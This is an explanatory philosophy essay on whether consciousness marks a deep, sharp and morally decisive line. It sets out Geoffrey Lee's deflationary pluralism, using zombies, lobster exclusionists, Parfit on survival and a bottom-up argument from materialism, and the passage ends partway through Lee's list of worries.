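# Is there a deep line between conscious beings and beings that are almost like them? Deflationary pluralism about consciousness

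## What is consciousness, and why is it thought to divide beings into two kinds?

A being has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like for that being to be in some state. Most people believe that some things have it (humans, dogs) and that others have none at all (rocks, tables). Most people also assume, without ever having stated it, that this difference matters a great deal, perhaps more than any other difference between things. Philosophers disagree about whether this could still be true if consciousness turned out to be a complicated physical property of brains. Geoffrey Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, argues that it could not. On the view he calls deflationary pluralism, consciousness is real but not uniquely significant, because other properties like it are about equally significant.

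When a person bites into a slice of lemon, acid sets off receptors on the tongue, the mouth waters, the face screws up and the hand puts the slice down. Litmus paper also reacts to acid, presumably without feeling anything, and an engineer could build a machine that detected the acid, pulled a face and dropped the slice. But the lemon also tastes sour to the person, and that felt sourness is an instance of phenomenal consciousness. *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers, 2002) gives other instances: seeing a vivid green, feeling a sharp pain, picturing the Eiffel Tower, deeply regretting something, and thinking that one is late. There is something it is like for a person to be in each of these states.

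English speakers also use the word "conscious" for several other things, which are easy to confuse. One is being awake, but a vivid dream feels like something even though the dreamer is asleep. Another is responding to one's surroundings, which a paralysed person may be unable to do while still feeling a great deal. A third is self-awareness, but someone too dazed to think about themselves may still have a splitting headache. In *The Light & the Room*, Andrew Y. Lee uses cases like these to distinguish the concepts, while allowing that there are probably important connections between them.

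Intelligence is also distinct from consciousness. A newborn baby can solve few problems, but hardly anyone doubts that it feels things. Geoffrey Lee puts certain intelligent computers alongside lobsters as beings that may be conscious or not without our ever knowing. Learning how intelligent such a computer is would not settle the question, because intelligence is a matter of what a system can do. Andrew Y. Lee reports that most people would count humans, dogs and octopuses as conscious, would deny that tables, plants and corporations are, and would leave open slugs, fetuses and future artificial intelligences. This is his impression, and he cites no survey for it, but it gives a fair idea of which cases seem easy and which seem hard.

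### What pain does, and what does it

The lemon example ran together what a state does and how it feels, which philosophers separate. Pain shows the difference best. Damage to the body typically causes pain, which makes a creature pull away, cry out, nurse the injury and avoid the cause next time. Pain also combines with other states, so someone in pain who believes there is aspirin in the cupboard will go to the cupboard. The functional role of pain consists of what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. The realizer is the physical state that fills this role in a particular kind of being. In humans it is some pattern of activity in neurons, and in a Martian with no neurons it would have to be something else. It isn't odd for one role to have many realizers. Chalmers points out that different bodies could also carry out digestion in different ways.

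He argues that explaining how a creature performs a function only requires finding the mechanism that performs it. He therefore calls it an "easy problem" to explain how a brain discriminates stimuli, reports information, monitors its own states or controls behaviour. Such problems are "easy" in the sense that we know what kind of explanation we need, even if finding it takes decades. The hard problem is to explain why any of this activity comes with experience, when it might have happened without it.

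Philosophers make that leftover question vivid by imagining a zombie, a being that is functionally or physically like a conscious one but has no experience. In the strict version, which Chalmers uses and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003) adopts, the zombie is like a human in every physical respect. If you prick its finger, the usual neurons fire, it yelps, and it asks for a plaster. According to the entry, some zombies would spend a lot of their time discussing consciousness. In a looser version, the zombie shares only our functional organization and has quite different insides, as an android might. This version is less exotic, because a philosopher who thinks an exact physical duplicate of a human must be conscious can still wonder whether an android is.

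Chalmers does not suppose that zombies exist, or that the laws of nature allow them. His argument against materialism needs less than that:

1. We can coherently conceive of zombies.
2. If we can conceive of them, they are possible in the widest sense. God, so to speak, could have made a world of them.
3. If they are possible in that sense, consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, since all the physical facts could have been in place without it.

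It follows that consciousness is not physical. A materialist has to reject one of the steps, and some of the main positions on mind and body differ over which step to reject.

Reductive materialism is the view that we can fully define consciousness in non-mental terms, either physical or functional. This would be a definition of consciousness itself, not of the word, as when a chemist defines water as H2O, and it might be extremely long. Geoffrey Lee describes the view without claiming to prove it. He thinks the most plausible version would define consciousness by a structure or organization among physical quantities such as mass and charge.

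Some materialists reject the first step of the zombie argument and say that zombies stop being conceivable once one thinks hard enough. Type-B materialists reject the second step. They think consciousness is a physical property, but that nobody can work this out just by reflecting on concepts, so zombies can be conceivable yet impossible. Similarly, nobody could have discovered that water is H2O just by thinking about the word, yet water could not have been anything else. Yetter-Chappell says in *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism* that most physicalists (another word for materialists) are type-B, though she thinks they are mistaken. Reductive materialists who think that the definition of consciousness can't be found by armchair reflection are type-B materialists, and Geoffrey Lee addresses his argument mainly to them.

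On a non-reductive view, consciousness cannot be fully defined in non-mental terms. The best-known example is dualism, which holds that consciousness is a further ingredient of the world, tied to brains by laws of nature somewhat as charge is tied to force. Geoffrey Lee also counts as non-reductive those who think that the physical facts settle all the facts about experience but that experience itself can't be defined in other terms. Dualists have at least one easy answer to why consciousness is so special, because a basic ingredient of reality belongs in any inventory of what there is. Its special status is harder to explain for a materialist who takes consciousness to be one complex arrangement of matter among others.

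### The light and the room

People who wonder whether a lobster or a robot is conscious often ask whether the lights are on inside. In this metaphor, a conscious being is lit inside and any other being is dark. Andrew Y. Lee thinks the metaphor is good, but he also thinks people use it in two ways without noticing.

On one reading, consciousness is subjectivity, which is what makes a being feel any way at all. On the other, it is phenomenal character, the whole of how it feels to be that being, which includes subjectivity. The two always occur together, just as a room is lit exactly when its light is on, but they are different properties. Two people may be the same in whatever makes each of them conscious while one has toothache and the other is listening to Schubert.

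He compares the pair to hue and colour. Hue is an aspect of colour, so two patches that differ in hue must differ in colour, but patches of the same hue can still differ in colour if one is paler. Likewise, two beings that differ in their light must differ in how it feels to be them, but beings with the same light differ in how it feels to be them all the time.

Scientific theories of consciousness can be read in the same two ways. According to global workspace theory, a being is conscious when it has a central system, the workspace, that makes information available to many other systems, such as memory and reasoning. On the light reading, consciousness is the workspace itself, while on the room reading it also includes the workspace's current contents, which change every time the being turns its head.

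The light reading suggests an on/off difference. Rooms can differ in endless ways, so nobody who thought only about rooms would be tempted to sort all beings into two kinds, but there seem to be just two answers to whether the lamp is on. Andrew Y. Lee points out that the lamp might still have a dimmer, in which case some beings would be more conscious than others, or it might come in several colours. Neither would blur the division, because even the dimmest light is on. Similarly, some objects have more mass than others, but whether an object has any mass at all is never a matter of degree. Only a being whose light was neither definitely on nor definitely off would blur the division. It would be a borderline case, as a middling pile of sand is a borderline case of a heap.

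He admits that the metaphor makes people inclined to think there are no borderline cases, but he sees this as an advantage because it makes clear what a real one would have to be. That inclination doesn't prove there are none. Before modern biology, some people felt just as sure that everything is either alive or not, but biologists later had to classify viruses, which don't fit clearly into either group.

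Much of his essay argues that the metaphor doesn't assume a theory. The metaphor leaves open whether physics can explain the light, how well we know our own experience, and whether the furniture keeps its colours when the lamp is off. He seems right about all of these, but the metaphor seems less neutral about importance. In an unlit room there is nothing to see, so someone who pictures minds this way has already half decided that a being without consciousness has nothing comparable to it, which is what Geoffrey Lee doubts.

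### Deep, sharp and morally decisive

The common picture contains at least three claims.

Galen Strawson sees a deep difference between conscious beings and others. In *Mental Reality* (1994), he calls the line between them "arguably the most important theoretical line to be drawn in the whole of reality," though he concedes that it may look unimportant to biologists and students of animal behaviour, who can do their work without regard to experience. Geoffrey Lee takes this passage as his starting point.

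Many people also have the strong intuition that the difference is sharp. On this view, either there is something it is like to be a given creature or there is not, and no creature could fall in between.

Whether a being is conscious determines whether it has moral status, which means mattering morally for its own sake. Kicking a stone wrongs nobody unless the stone belongs to someone or hits someone, and the natural explanation is that the stone feels nothing. Sentientism is the doctrine that only beings capable of conscious experience have moral status.

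These three claims are usually made together, but any one of them could be true without the other two. Suppose a vet gives a dog the larger worming tablet if her scales show 10.0 kilograms or more, and the smaller one if they show 9.9 or less. That line is sharp, but it is neither deep nor morally important. The line between living and non-living things is arguably deep, at least by the standards of biology. But it is not sharp if viruses are borderline cases, and it does not decide moral status, since bacteria are alive and few people worry about what they owe them. The ability to understand a proposed operation well enough to consent to it is morally decisive, but teenagers acquire it gradually, and nobody would call this bundle of ordinary skills a deep division in reality.

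Consciousness might resemble any of these. If it depended on an exact threshold in the brain, a creature just below the threshold could be almost indistinguishable from one just above it, and the line between them would be as sharp as the vet's and perhaps no deeper. So an argument against one of the three claims does not automatically count against the others. In people's thinking, though, the claims support each other. Geoffrey Lee suspects that the divide seems deep partly because it feels sharp.

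### Three kinds of significance, and naturalness

Geoffrey Lee distinguishes three senses in which consciousness seems "deep" or "important". It seems to have descriptive significance, because a description of our part of the universe that left it out would miss something major. It seems to have epistemic significance, because it matters to what we know. Consciously seeing a cup on the table appears to justify the belief that it is there, and we seem to know our own experiences more intimately than we know anything else. It also seems to have moral significance, as the source of much of what is valuable in a life and as something a being must have if others are to respect it for its own sake.

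Philosophers still debate all of this. Geoffrey Lee and Adam Pautz's *The Importance of Being Conscious* (2026), a volume of new essays, has one part on moral significance and two on how moral and epistemic significance depend on what consciousness is.

The claim that the line is deep is mainly a claim about descriptive significance. Geoffrey Lee makes it precise using the notion of naturalness, which is the degree to which a property marks a real similarity in the world. Two electrons are alike in mass and charge, whatever anyone thinks about them, and having a certain charge is as natural as properties get. Suppose we invented a word, "banatron", that applied to all electrons and all bananas and to nothing else. Being a banatron would be close to the bottom of the scale, because electrons and bananas are not alike in any comparable way, and we would learn almost nothing about a thing from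 being told it was a banatron. Being a labrador is somewhere in between, and Lee doubts that there is any precise fact about how its naturalness compares with that of being a rhododendron.

A tradition that goes back to Nelson Goodman rejects this notion and holds that some groupings merely interest us more than others, given our purposes. Geoffrey Lee answers that if this were right, two electrons would be objectively no more similar than an electron and a banana, which he finds unbelievable. He sides with David Armstrong and David Lewis, who did the most to bring naturalness into current metaphysics. But one can agree with Lee about electrons and bananas and still be unsure how to rank anything as complicated as a mind.

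Using this notion, we can state the claim of depth precisely as the claim that consciousness is outstandingly natural. If it is, a human and an octopus, both conscious, would have something in common that a zombie lacks, even if the zombie worked much more like the human than the octopus does.

The moral claim seems to rest on the claim that consciousness marks a large natural difference. Almost everyone would say that a person's pain is bad and that the state with the same functional role in a zombie is not. Asked why, they would say that the zombie's state is nothing like real pain, so the moral difference follows from a large difference in nature. Geoffrey Lee grants that someone could instead treat the moral difference as basic, with no large natural difference beneath it, but he thinks this would depart from how people normally think. He therefore discusses the naturalness of consciousness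 before its value.

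## What is deflationary pluralism about consciousness?

Deflationary pluralists can accept that consciousness is a real similarity between the beings that have it, and that it matters a great deal. They deny only that it is far more significant than any comparable property.

Geoffrey Lee worked out the view in a draft dated January 2012. His chapter of the same title later appeared in *Blockheads!* (MIT Press, 2019), a collection of essays on the philosopher Ned Block. Block wrote a four-page reply, *Geoff Lee's Hegemony of the Third Person*. In the draft, Lee defends the view only on the assumption that reductive materialism is true.

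In the draft, Lee's pluralist allows that consciousness may be quite natural, do a lot of causal work and be valuable. Consciousness would be no less significant if similar properties were equally significant. The view is easily mistaken for a stronger one. Ian Phillips, reviewing *Blockheads!* for *Mind*, describes the chapter as concerned with the significance "(or lack thereof)" of consciousness. Alex Madva's *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (2019) counts Lee among those who argue for its "normative insignificance". The draft does not go that far, though Madva also has a 2014 paper of Lee's in mind.

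The view is also independent of any position on the hard problem. Someone could believe we will never explain why brain activity comes with experience, and still think consciousness is nothing special in the universe and interesting only because it puzzles us. Lee suggests that one could read the philosopher Colin McGinn this way. Conversely, some philosophers, such as David Lewis, thought we can connect consciousness with its functional role just by analysing our concepts. They saw no unbridgeable explanatory gap, but they could still agree with Strawson that no theoretical line is more important than the one around conscious beings.

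### From consciousness-like to quasi-conscious

Lee first defines a consciousness-like property as one whose functional role is similar to the role consciousness has in humans. Likewise, a state is pain-like if it does roughly what pain does in us, so the state that makes a zombie yelp and ask for a plaster is pain-like. The definition doesn't address whether consciousness-like properties are important.

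How similar the roles are depends on what we count as part of the role. We might count only what everybody knows, such as the fact that people in pain try to get away from whatever is hurting them. Or we might count what psychologists have to discover. For example, perhaps fairly separate systems handle the different kinds of perception, a selective mechanism lets some of their output into a short-term memory, and the brain then stores this information for longer or uses it to guide action. A robot could match everything ordinary people know about pain without having any of this machinery. We could also count only what every conscious being must have, or include what merely happens to be true of conscious humans. Lee doesn't choose between these options, so there are many versions of his view.

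A being is quasi-conscious if it has a consciousness-like property that is as significant as consciousness. Significance may be descriptive, epistemic or moral, so we have to say which kind we mean. For example, an alien's perceptual states might justify its beliefs about cups as well as ours justify our beliefs, even if nothing that happened to the alien mattered as much as human pain. The alien would then be quasi-conscious epistemically but not morally.

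A being can have a consciousness-like property without being quasi-conscious. Block imagined a billion people who use two-way radios to run an artificial body and together reproduce the functional organization of a single mind. If they succeed, the whole system has a state that plays the role pain plays in us. Some philosophers are confident that the system feels nothing, and one of them might add that nothing in it matters the way pain does. In Lee's terms, this philosopher thinks that the system's state is pain-like but that the system is not even quasi-conscious. A pluralist can agree, and can hold that quasi-consciousness requires a closer similarity to us than such a system could have.

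According to Lee, common sense holds that, necessarily, all and only conscious beings are quasi-conscious. The "all" part is close to trivial, since a conscious being has a property as significant as consciousness, namely consciousness itself. The "only" part is a substantive claim, because it requires that nothing else that plays a similar role be as significant. On the ordinary view nothing else comes close, since anything that played that role without experience would lack what matters.

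Pluralists deny this other half. They think there are ways of being quasi-conscious without being conscious. This claim is about what is possible, so they don't have to think that any such being exists or that anyone will ever build one.

Eric Schwitzgebel takes the opposing view in *AI Mimics and AI Children*. He proposes that one of the various properties the word "consciousness" might pick out "blazes out" when we think about the examples. He admits that we can't yet define it or say exactly what its functional role is, but he thinks that we all know what it is and care intensely whether an earthworm or an ant has it or is blank inside.

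A pluralist can agree that consciousness stands out to us. But an alien might have a consciousness-like property that plays the same role for it as consciousness does for us, including making it think and talk about its own inner life. The alien would presumably report that one property stands out, and it would mean its own. We might be right and the alien wrong, but our being so impressed by consciousness is weak evidence that it is unique, since the alien would be just as impressed by something else.

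### Where the rivals come from

Pluralists can disagree about which properties are as significant as consciousness. Lee sorts the candidates into three families.

The closest rivals are small variations on consciousness. These properties have very slightly different boundaries, so they apply to nearly all the same beings. Lee's lobster example below is about one of them.

Other rivals are properties that humans already have, at different levels of functional description. We can describe what a brain does coarsely (it pools information from the senses and uses it to guide action), in more detail (a selective mechanism controls what gets into short-term memory), or all the way down to individual neurons. Each description picks out a property that we share with everything else that fits it. Suppose consciousness requires the selective mechanism. A creature that pooled information without one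 would not be conscious, but it would still share the coarser property with us. A pluralist about levels thinks that the level at which consciousness is found is no more significant than the levels above and below it. If the coarser property is as significant as consciousness, this creature is quasi-conscious.

The most exotic rivals are properties that no human has. Suppose, as Lee does for illustration, that consciousness in humans involves neurons all over the brain firing in step about forty times a second, and that this synchronized firing combines information from the brain's separate systems. Now imagine aliens who also combine information but have nothing like neurons and no synchronized firing, and assume that they are therefore not conscious. On the ordinary view, these aliens are deeply different from us. They have no inner experience, so they are in a poor position to know things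 and lack the moral status of human beings. A pluralist replies that whatever combines information in them may be just as significant as synchronized firing is in us. Superficialists would say that the aliens are conscious because they share our high-level organization, but Lee rejects superficialism on other grounds.

The last two families challenge different claims about how special consciousness is. Consciousness is locally outstanding if it stands out from the other properties that humans have, and globally outstanding if it stands out from every consciousness-like property that any being could have. Someone who accepts only alien rivals can agree that consciousness is locally outstanding, but holds that the aliens have a property that stands out just as much. Someone who thinks that no level of description stands out denies even the local claim.

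Quasi-conscious beings also don't need to share some deeper feature that explains why they all matter. One might resemble us in its perception and memory, and another in quite different respects. Lee compares this with fundamental properties in physics. If one particle has mass and another has charge, both have a fundamental property, but this alone doesn't make them alike in any interesting way. Similarly, quasi-conscious beings might have nothing in common except that each has some significant consciousness-like property.

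### The lobster exclusionists

Suppose that lobsters are only just conscious, so that our word "conscious" would not have applied to them if their nervous systems had been slightly different. Lee imagines another community, the lobster exclusionists, who use the word very much as we do. They might apply it to each other and to dogs, and withhold it from rocks. But their boundary is in a slightly different place, and lobsters fall outside it. Their word therefore stands for a slightly different property from ours.

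Both communities accept the sentence "if lobsters are conscious, boiling them alive is wrong". In our language "lobsters are conscious" is true, so we conclude that boiling them alive is wrong. In the exclusionists' language it is false, so the shared sentence gives them no reason to stop. To conclude that boiling lobsters is fine, they also need the principle that there is nothing wrong with boiling an animal that isn't conscious, which plenty of people in our own community would accept.

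The two communities could agree about how the lobster nervous system works and that lobsters thrash in the pot. Neither has made a mistake in logic. They even seem to share a moral principle, at least in wording.

According to the mildest form of deflationary pluralism, the exclusionists' way of classifying animals is as reasonable as ours, and the property they keep track of is as significant as the one we keep track of. Common sense holds instead that their concept fails to pick out what is morally important, so they can't represent the similarity between humans and lobsters that ought to change how they cook. We could tell them that their cooking hurts the lobster, but in their sense of "hurts", which has a slightly different boundary from ours, it doesn't. They could complain in turn that we have lumped lobsters together with the beings that really feel things. On the mild deflationary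 view, neither complaint is justified.

It doesn't follow that both verdicts about boiling are right. "Wrong" presumably means the same thing in both communities, so they do disagree about what to do with an actual lobster. If the two properties matter equally, the exclusionists seem to have a reason to change their minds, because the lobster has our property, which matters as much as the one it lacks. But then we would have to reconsider creatures just below our own line, and it isn't obvious where this would stop. Lee uses the example to compare the two concepts and doesn't say what should happen to the lobster.

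He expects that most materialists will accept this mildest form on reflection, even though it conflicts with common sense, because it is hard to see how a property that differs only very slightly from consciousness could be much less significant. A dualist could explain this with a law of nature that attaches experience to some nervous systems, including those of lobsters, and not to others. Lobsters would then have a further ingredient, and the exclusionists' word would leave out some of the beings that have it. For a materialist, there is no further ingredient, and the creatures on either side of the line may just have slightly more or less of the same kind of physical organization.

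This seems right as far as it goes, but the mildest form of the view is easy to accept only if the line does not fall at a real break in nature. Moving a boundary slightly away from such a break can make a category much less natural. Under ordinary pressure, water below 0°C is normally ice. A word for water below 1°C would have almost the same boundary, but it would group ice with very cold liquid and be less useful for most purposes. If nervous systems changed as abruptly at the edge of consciousness as water does at its freezing point, the exclusionists might have missed something even if materialism is true.

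Lee spends little time on small variations because he thinks they are the least controversial case. He concentrates on other levels of description and on alien realizers, where pluralism conflicts more sharply with how people ordinarily think.

### Survival and its substitutes

Geoffrey Lee models his view on Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. We tend to see an absolute difference between living on and dying, which ends our experience for good. Parfit believed that being the same person over time consists in certain physical or psychological relations between earlier and later stages of a life. According to Lee, Parfit concluded that relations like these could not create such a deep difference.

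Teletransportation is the best-known case. A machine records every detail of a woman's body, destroys the body, and builds an exact copy on Mars out of new material. Perhaps the person who steps out on Mars is someone else, and the original woman has died. On Parfit's view, she may still have got something just as good as survival.

In this comparison, being conscious is like surviving, and being quasi-conscious is like getting something just as good. The traveller might stop existing but keep what she cared about in survival, and an alien might likewise lack consciousness but have something just as significant.

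Geoffrey Lee admits that the comparison with Parfit fails in two ways. Parfit was interested only in the practical and moral importance of personal identity, whereas pluralists may also be making claims about which properties are natural, or about what consciousness contributes to knowledge. Someone could therefore hold a mixed position, accepting those claims but not the moral one. Andrew Y. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, argues that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, a being for whom things can go well or badly. If he is right, the aliens without neurons have no welfare, however remarkable their inner workings are. Geoffrey Lee defines the moral version of pluralism in his draft, but his detailed argument is for the version about naturalness.

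The other difference, which seems more important, is that Parfit had a replacement for personal identity. He thought that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, roughly the links of memory, intention and character that tie one stage of a life to the next. He could therefore advise a nervous traveller to ask whether someone on Mars will be linked to her in this way, instead of whether she will survive. Pluralists about consciousness don't claim that some other property matters far more than the rest. They can tell people who worry about lobsters that they may be asking the wrong question, but they have no single better question to suggest. This makes their view harder to live by than Parfit's, but it isn't evidence that the view is false.

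### Empty questions

Parfit thought that in some cases, such as teletransportation, it is an empty question whether the person will still exist. An empty question may have an answer, but the answer would not tell us where any significant boundary lies.

For example, in 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, so the question of whether Pluto is a planet has an answer. But someone who already knew Pluto's size, its orbit and what else is out there would learn very little about the solar system from that answer, because astronomers could have chosen another definition that was arguably about as good.

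Lee takes his account of empty questions from Theodore Sider's *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). On Lee's reading, Sider holds that there are empty questions about whether a concept applies if and only if some form of deflationary pluralism is true of that concept. No nearby property seems as natural as being an electron, so the question of whether a particle is an electron is never empty. "Planet" has several good candidate meanings that are close together, and Pluto is a planet on some of them but not others. If consciousness also has equally significant rivals, then some questions about who is conscious could be empty in the same way.

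Lee is thinking here of problem cases, such as lobsters, certain robots and aliens, and some states of the human mind. The question of whether something is conscious is empty only when the answer depends on which of several similar properties "conscious" stands for. Pluralists therefore don't have to say that it is an empty question whether a patient has come round from an anaesthetic. In an ordinary human, consciousness and the properties most like it presumably come and go more or less together, so a nurse who finds out that the patient is conscious learns something important, whichever of these properties her word stands for.

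The question must also come from someone who already knows how the creature works. If an oracle told a biologist who knew little about lobsters that they were conscious, she could learn a lot, because she could infer that their nervous systems were more like ours than she had supposed. But Lee thinks that once she knows every physical fact about lobsters, the oracle may have nothing substantive left to tell her.

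Parfit rejected this view of consciousness. In a 1995 paper, he imagines that we know everything about the behaviour and neurophysiology of a creature very unlike ourselves, such as an insect or an extraterrestrial. It wriggles vigorously, apparently because of an injury, and we ask whether it is conscious and in great pain, or merely an "insentient machine". A behaviourist might say that these are two descriptions of the same state of affairs. Parfit found that "incredible". He believed that they are different possibilities, either of which might be true.

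Lee suspects that many reductive materialists would side with Parfit, and thinks they would be mistaken. The passage is persuasive partly because the words "insentient machine" bring to mind something like a clockwork toy. But we have already settled all the facts about the creature's nervous system. Even if it is not in pain, it is in some complicated state that makes it wriggle and perhaps guard the wound, and this state may be very similar to pain. The pluralist claims that this state might be as significant as pain whether or not our word "pain" applies to it, which doesn't require saying that agony is no different from nothing at all.

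Even so, this is harder to believe than Parfit's claims about survival. Teletransportation is a strange case, and people can come to distrust their first reactions to it. But everyone has been in pain, and it seems obvious that there is a fact about whether the wriggling creature is in agony, and that this fact matters enormously. Parfit could treat personal identity as less important than we think without questioning this conviction. Lee claims that reductive materialists have to question it, because no complex material property could make as deep a difference in nature as Parfit's two possibilities would require.

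## Does materialism lead to deflationary pluralism?

Geoffrey Lee argues for pluralism by asking who is best placed to judge how significant consciousness is. His argument has six steps:

1. If reductive materialism is true, consciousness is a complex physical property.
2. If consciousness is a complex physical property, introspection does not reveal its nature.
3. The significance of a complex property depends on its nature, perhaps together with the physical circumstances in which it occurs.
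4. So if reductive materialism is true, we can judge the significance of consciousness better from the outside, by studying what it is, than from the inside, by having it.
5. From the outside, some other consciousness-like properties look just as significant as consciousness.
6. So if reductive materialism is true, we have reason to accept deflationary pluralism.

Lee calls this a master argument because it has a version for each kind of significance, though he works out only the one about naturalness in detail. He words the fifth step in terms of quasi-consciousness, which he has already defined as equal in significance to consciousness, so the step is informative only if we read it as a claim about consciousness-like properties.

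The first step spells out what reductive materialism is. The second is also hard for most materialists to deny. A woman with a headache can attend to it as closely as she likes without discovering which pattern of brain activity it consists in. If materialism is true, it does consist in something of this kind, so she is acquainted with her headache but doesn't know what it is. Philosophers such as David Lewis, who thought we could define mental states by analysing our concepts, would disagree, but type-B materialists can't.

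Lee concludes from this that a being that had never experienced anything could know better than we do what consciousness is. It would only have to know which complex property our word "consciousness" stands for, and we don't know that yet.

### An observer without experience

Lee imagines a super-intelligent alien scientist who isn't conscious and never introspects. It thinks of mental states only as a theorist does, somewhat as we think of magnetic fields. It knows everything about how human brains work and about the aliens without neurons who combine information by some other means.

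Lee doubts that this scientist, comparing the humans with the aliens, would find a special feature that all the humans had and all the aliens lacked, and that mattered far more than their many other differences. He also doubts that it would find one level that stood out if it described a human brain at every level from the whole system down to single cells. He allows that we may trust our ordinary beliefs about the importance of consciousness until we have a reason not to. But once we know what consciousness is, we should expect someone who studies it from the outside to be able to confirm those beliefs, and if they can't, we should reconsider them.

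One might object that the scientist is poorly placed to judge the significance of consciousness, just as a deaf acoustician could know everything about the sound waves in a concert hall and still be a poor judge of the concert. Lee replies that if consciousness is a complex physical property, having it doesn't tell us what it is. People likewise had livers long before anyone knew what livers did. On this view, the scientist knows more about the thing whose significance is in question.

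This reply works better for naturalness than for value. The acoustician is an excellent judge of whether two sounds are physically alike, and naturalness is a matter of real likeness. But a scientist that has never felt anything might see nothing bad in human agony, or in anything else, and might rank human pain level with the aliens' pain-like states only for that reason. So the thought experiment supports the moral version of pluralism much less than the version about naturalness, unless we can assume that the scientist recognizes value where it exists.

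### Bottom-up and top-down

Lee calls the scientist's method "bottom-up". A bottom-up judge finds out which physical property consciousness is, considers how significant such a property could be, and revises her opinion of consciousness if necessary. A top-down judge also accepts that consciousness is a physical property, but she starts from her conviction that consciousness is enormously significant and concludes that whichever physical property it turns out to be must be too.

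Mark Johnston drew a very similar distinction in a dispute with Derek Parfit about survival, which Hidalgo (2024) describes in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism*. Johnston took Parfit to argue that being the same person over time consists in other facts, about bodies and psychological connections, and that if one fact consists in others, only those others can matter, so personal identity itself can never be what matters. Johnston called this "the argument from below". He objected that if materialism is true, the second premise implies that nothing matters at all, because everything consists in facts about particles and it doesn't matter in itself where any particle goes. He concluded that a whole can have value that doesn't just come from the value of its parts. For example, a painting can be valuable for its own sake even though the paint and the canvas aren't.

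Parfit partly conceded, restricting his principle to cases in which the connection between the two sets of facts is purely conceptual. If we know that there is a small group of trees on a hill, we learn nothing more about the hill by being told there is a copse on it, so whatever matters about the copse must already matter about the trees. Parfit thought that survival was like the copse, but that facts about particles were different, because someone who knew about every particle in a person would still have a lot to learn about that person. Johnston replied that we can't discover what survival consists in just by thinking about our concepts, and that Parfit himself had allowed that good evidence of reincarnation would count against his view. Hidalgo thinks Johnston had the better argument, and defends a more radical view of persons that he finds in Buddhist philosophy.

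Parfit's restricted principle doesn't work against type-B materialists about consciousness, who think the connection between consciousness and the brain is not conceptual. If Lee needed that principle, his argument would fail for the people it is mainly meant for. But he only needs the weaker claim that significance depends on a property's whole nature, which includes how its parts fit together. The value of a painting also depends on how the paint is arranged, and we can admit this without thinking each dab is valuable. So Johnston's worry about particles doesn't undermine Lee's third step. But it does give the top-down judge some support, since we usually find out a painting is good by looking at it, not by working up from a list of pigments.

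#### Golden dust

Lee considers an example that seems to favour judging from the top down. In Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials* novels, a golden dust is in some way the basis of consciousness. Pullman means something closer to self-consciousness, but Lee asks us to suppose it is phenomenal consciousness. The heroine, Lyra, learns that the dust is leaking out of the world and tries to stop it. She cares about the dust because it is connected with consciousness, and it would be perverse of her to decide that consciousness can't be worth much if it is only dust.

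Lee thinks the example is misleading because readers naturally imagine that the dust causes consciousness, and find it hard to imagine that the dust is consciousness. If the dust only causes consciousness, the story is dualist, and consciousness is a further ingredient of the world. A bottom-up judge would agree that this ingredient was highly significant, and that the dust was significant for producing it.

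That may well be how people read the novels, but Lee doesn't say how Lyra should react if she became convinced that consciousness was the dust itself, with no further ingredient. Most people would probably want her to continue her quest, and a pluralist can agree. Lyra could have good reason to save the golden dust even if the inhabitants of another world had silver dust that did something comparable for them. The story would count against pluralism only if she also had a reason to let the silver dust drain away.

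#### Truth and truth*

John Hawthorne raises a more general difficulty in *Craziness and metasemantics* (2007), which Lee discusses. Suppose that truth is a complex relation between sentences or thoughts and the world. If we alter its definition slightly, we get another relation, truth*. The two nearly always coincide, but a few sentences are true* and false. The two relations would look very similar from the outside, so a bottom-up judge would presumably consider them about equally significant. But someone wondering whether his hair is on fire cares whether it is true that his hair is on fire, not whether it is true*.

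Hawthorne thinks we are right to care far more about truth, although only people who use the concept can see why. He concludes that we must judge the significance of truth, belief and knowledge from the top down. Someone could easily extend this conclusion to consciousness.

Lee says that a full answer would have to examine each of these concepts separately, which he doesn't attempt. His general answer is that if a property's significance depends on its definition (and perhaps its physical circumstances), it is hard to see why someone who knew these things wouldn't be in the best position to judge it. It is also hard to see how the supposed insight from the inside would work. This doesn't resolve Hawthorne's example. Lee doesn't say whether truth is more significant than truth*, and if it is, he still needs to explain how an outsider could tell.

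Truth may matter more than truth* because of ordinary facts that an outside observer could recognise without any special insight. The man in Hawthorne's example cares about fire. If it is true* that his hair is on fire but his hair isn't on fire, he doesn't need a bucket of water, and an observer who understood combustion and skin could see that. The observer could also see that people who acted on whatever was true* would sometimes pour water on themselves when there was no fire. Nobody has offered a similar explanation of why pain should matter so much more than the pain-like state of Lee's aliens. So Hawthorne's example may be less of a threat to bottom-up judgement than it looks, though a defender of common sense could reply that pain matters without any further explanation.

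### What makes a complicated property natural?

The fifth step of the master argument depends on how we measure naturalness. Few people doubt that mass and charge are more natural than being an electron or a banana. But if reductive materialism is true, consciousness isn't a basic physical property, and philosophers disagree about what makes one non-basic property more natural than another.

Some deny that there are any such differences, a view Lee calls high-level nihilism. On this view, only the basic properties are natural, and "tree", "recession" and "mind" are all equally arbitrary ways of grouping particles. Consciousness then has no special depth, but neither does anything else above basic physics. Lee thinks the view is false and wants an argument that doesn't rely on it.

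According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, David Lewis took fundamental physics as the best guide to the perfectly natural properties, and measured the naturalness of any other property by the length of its shortest definition in terms of them. The outside observer could apply this measure without having any experiences, since it would only need to compare definitions. But the measure gives strange results. It makes the pointless category "either negatively charged or more than a gram in mass" much more natural than "labrador", because we could define the first in a single line, while a definition of the second in terms of mass, charge and position might fill a library, and perhaps would never end.

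Hawthorne concludes from such problems that we should stop trying to define high-level naturalness and accept it as a basic feature of the world. Jonathan Schaffer also defends a view on which some properties are simply more natural than others. This would let materialists hold that consciousness is special. Consciousness could have almost the same physical definition as some rival and still be far more natural, and the observer might know both definitions without noticing the difference in naturalness.

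Lee has four worries about this.

The first is that the view is odd for a reductive materialist, who hoped to explain the high-level world in terms of basic physical facts and now has to add a basic fact about how natural each high-level property is.

The second concerns knowledge. If an observer who knows every physical fact can't tell which high-level properties are natural, it is unclear why we should think we can. Scientists already have to infer what they can't observe from their observations. On this view, even someone who knew everything about the particles would still have to guess which large-scale patterns were natural.

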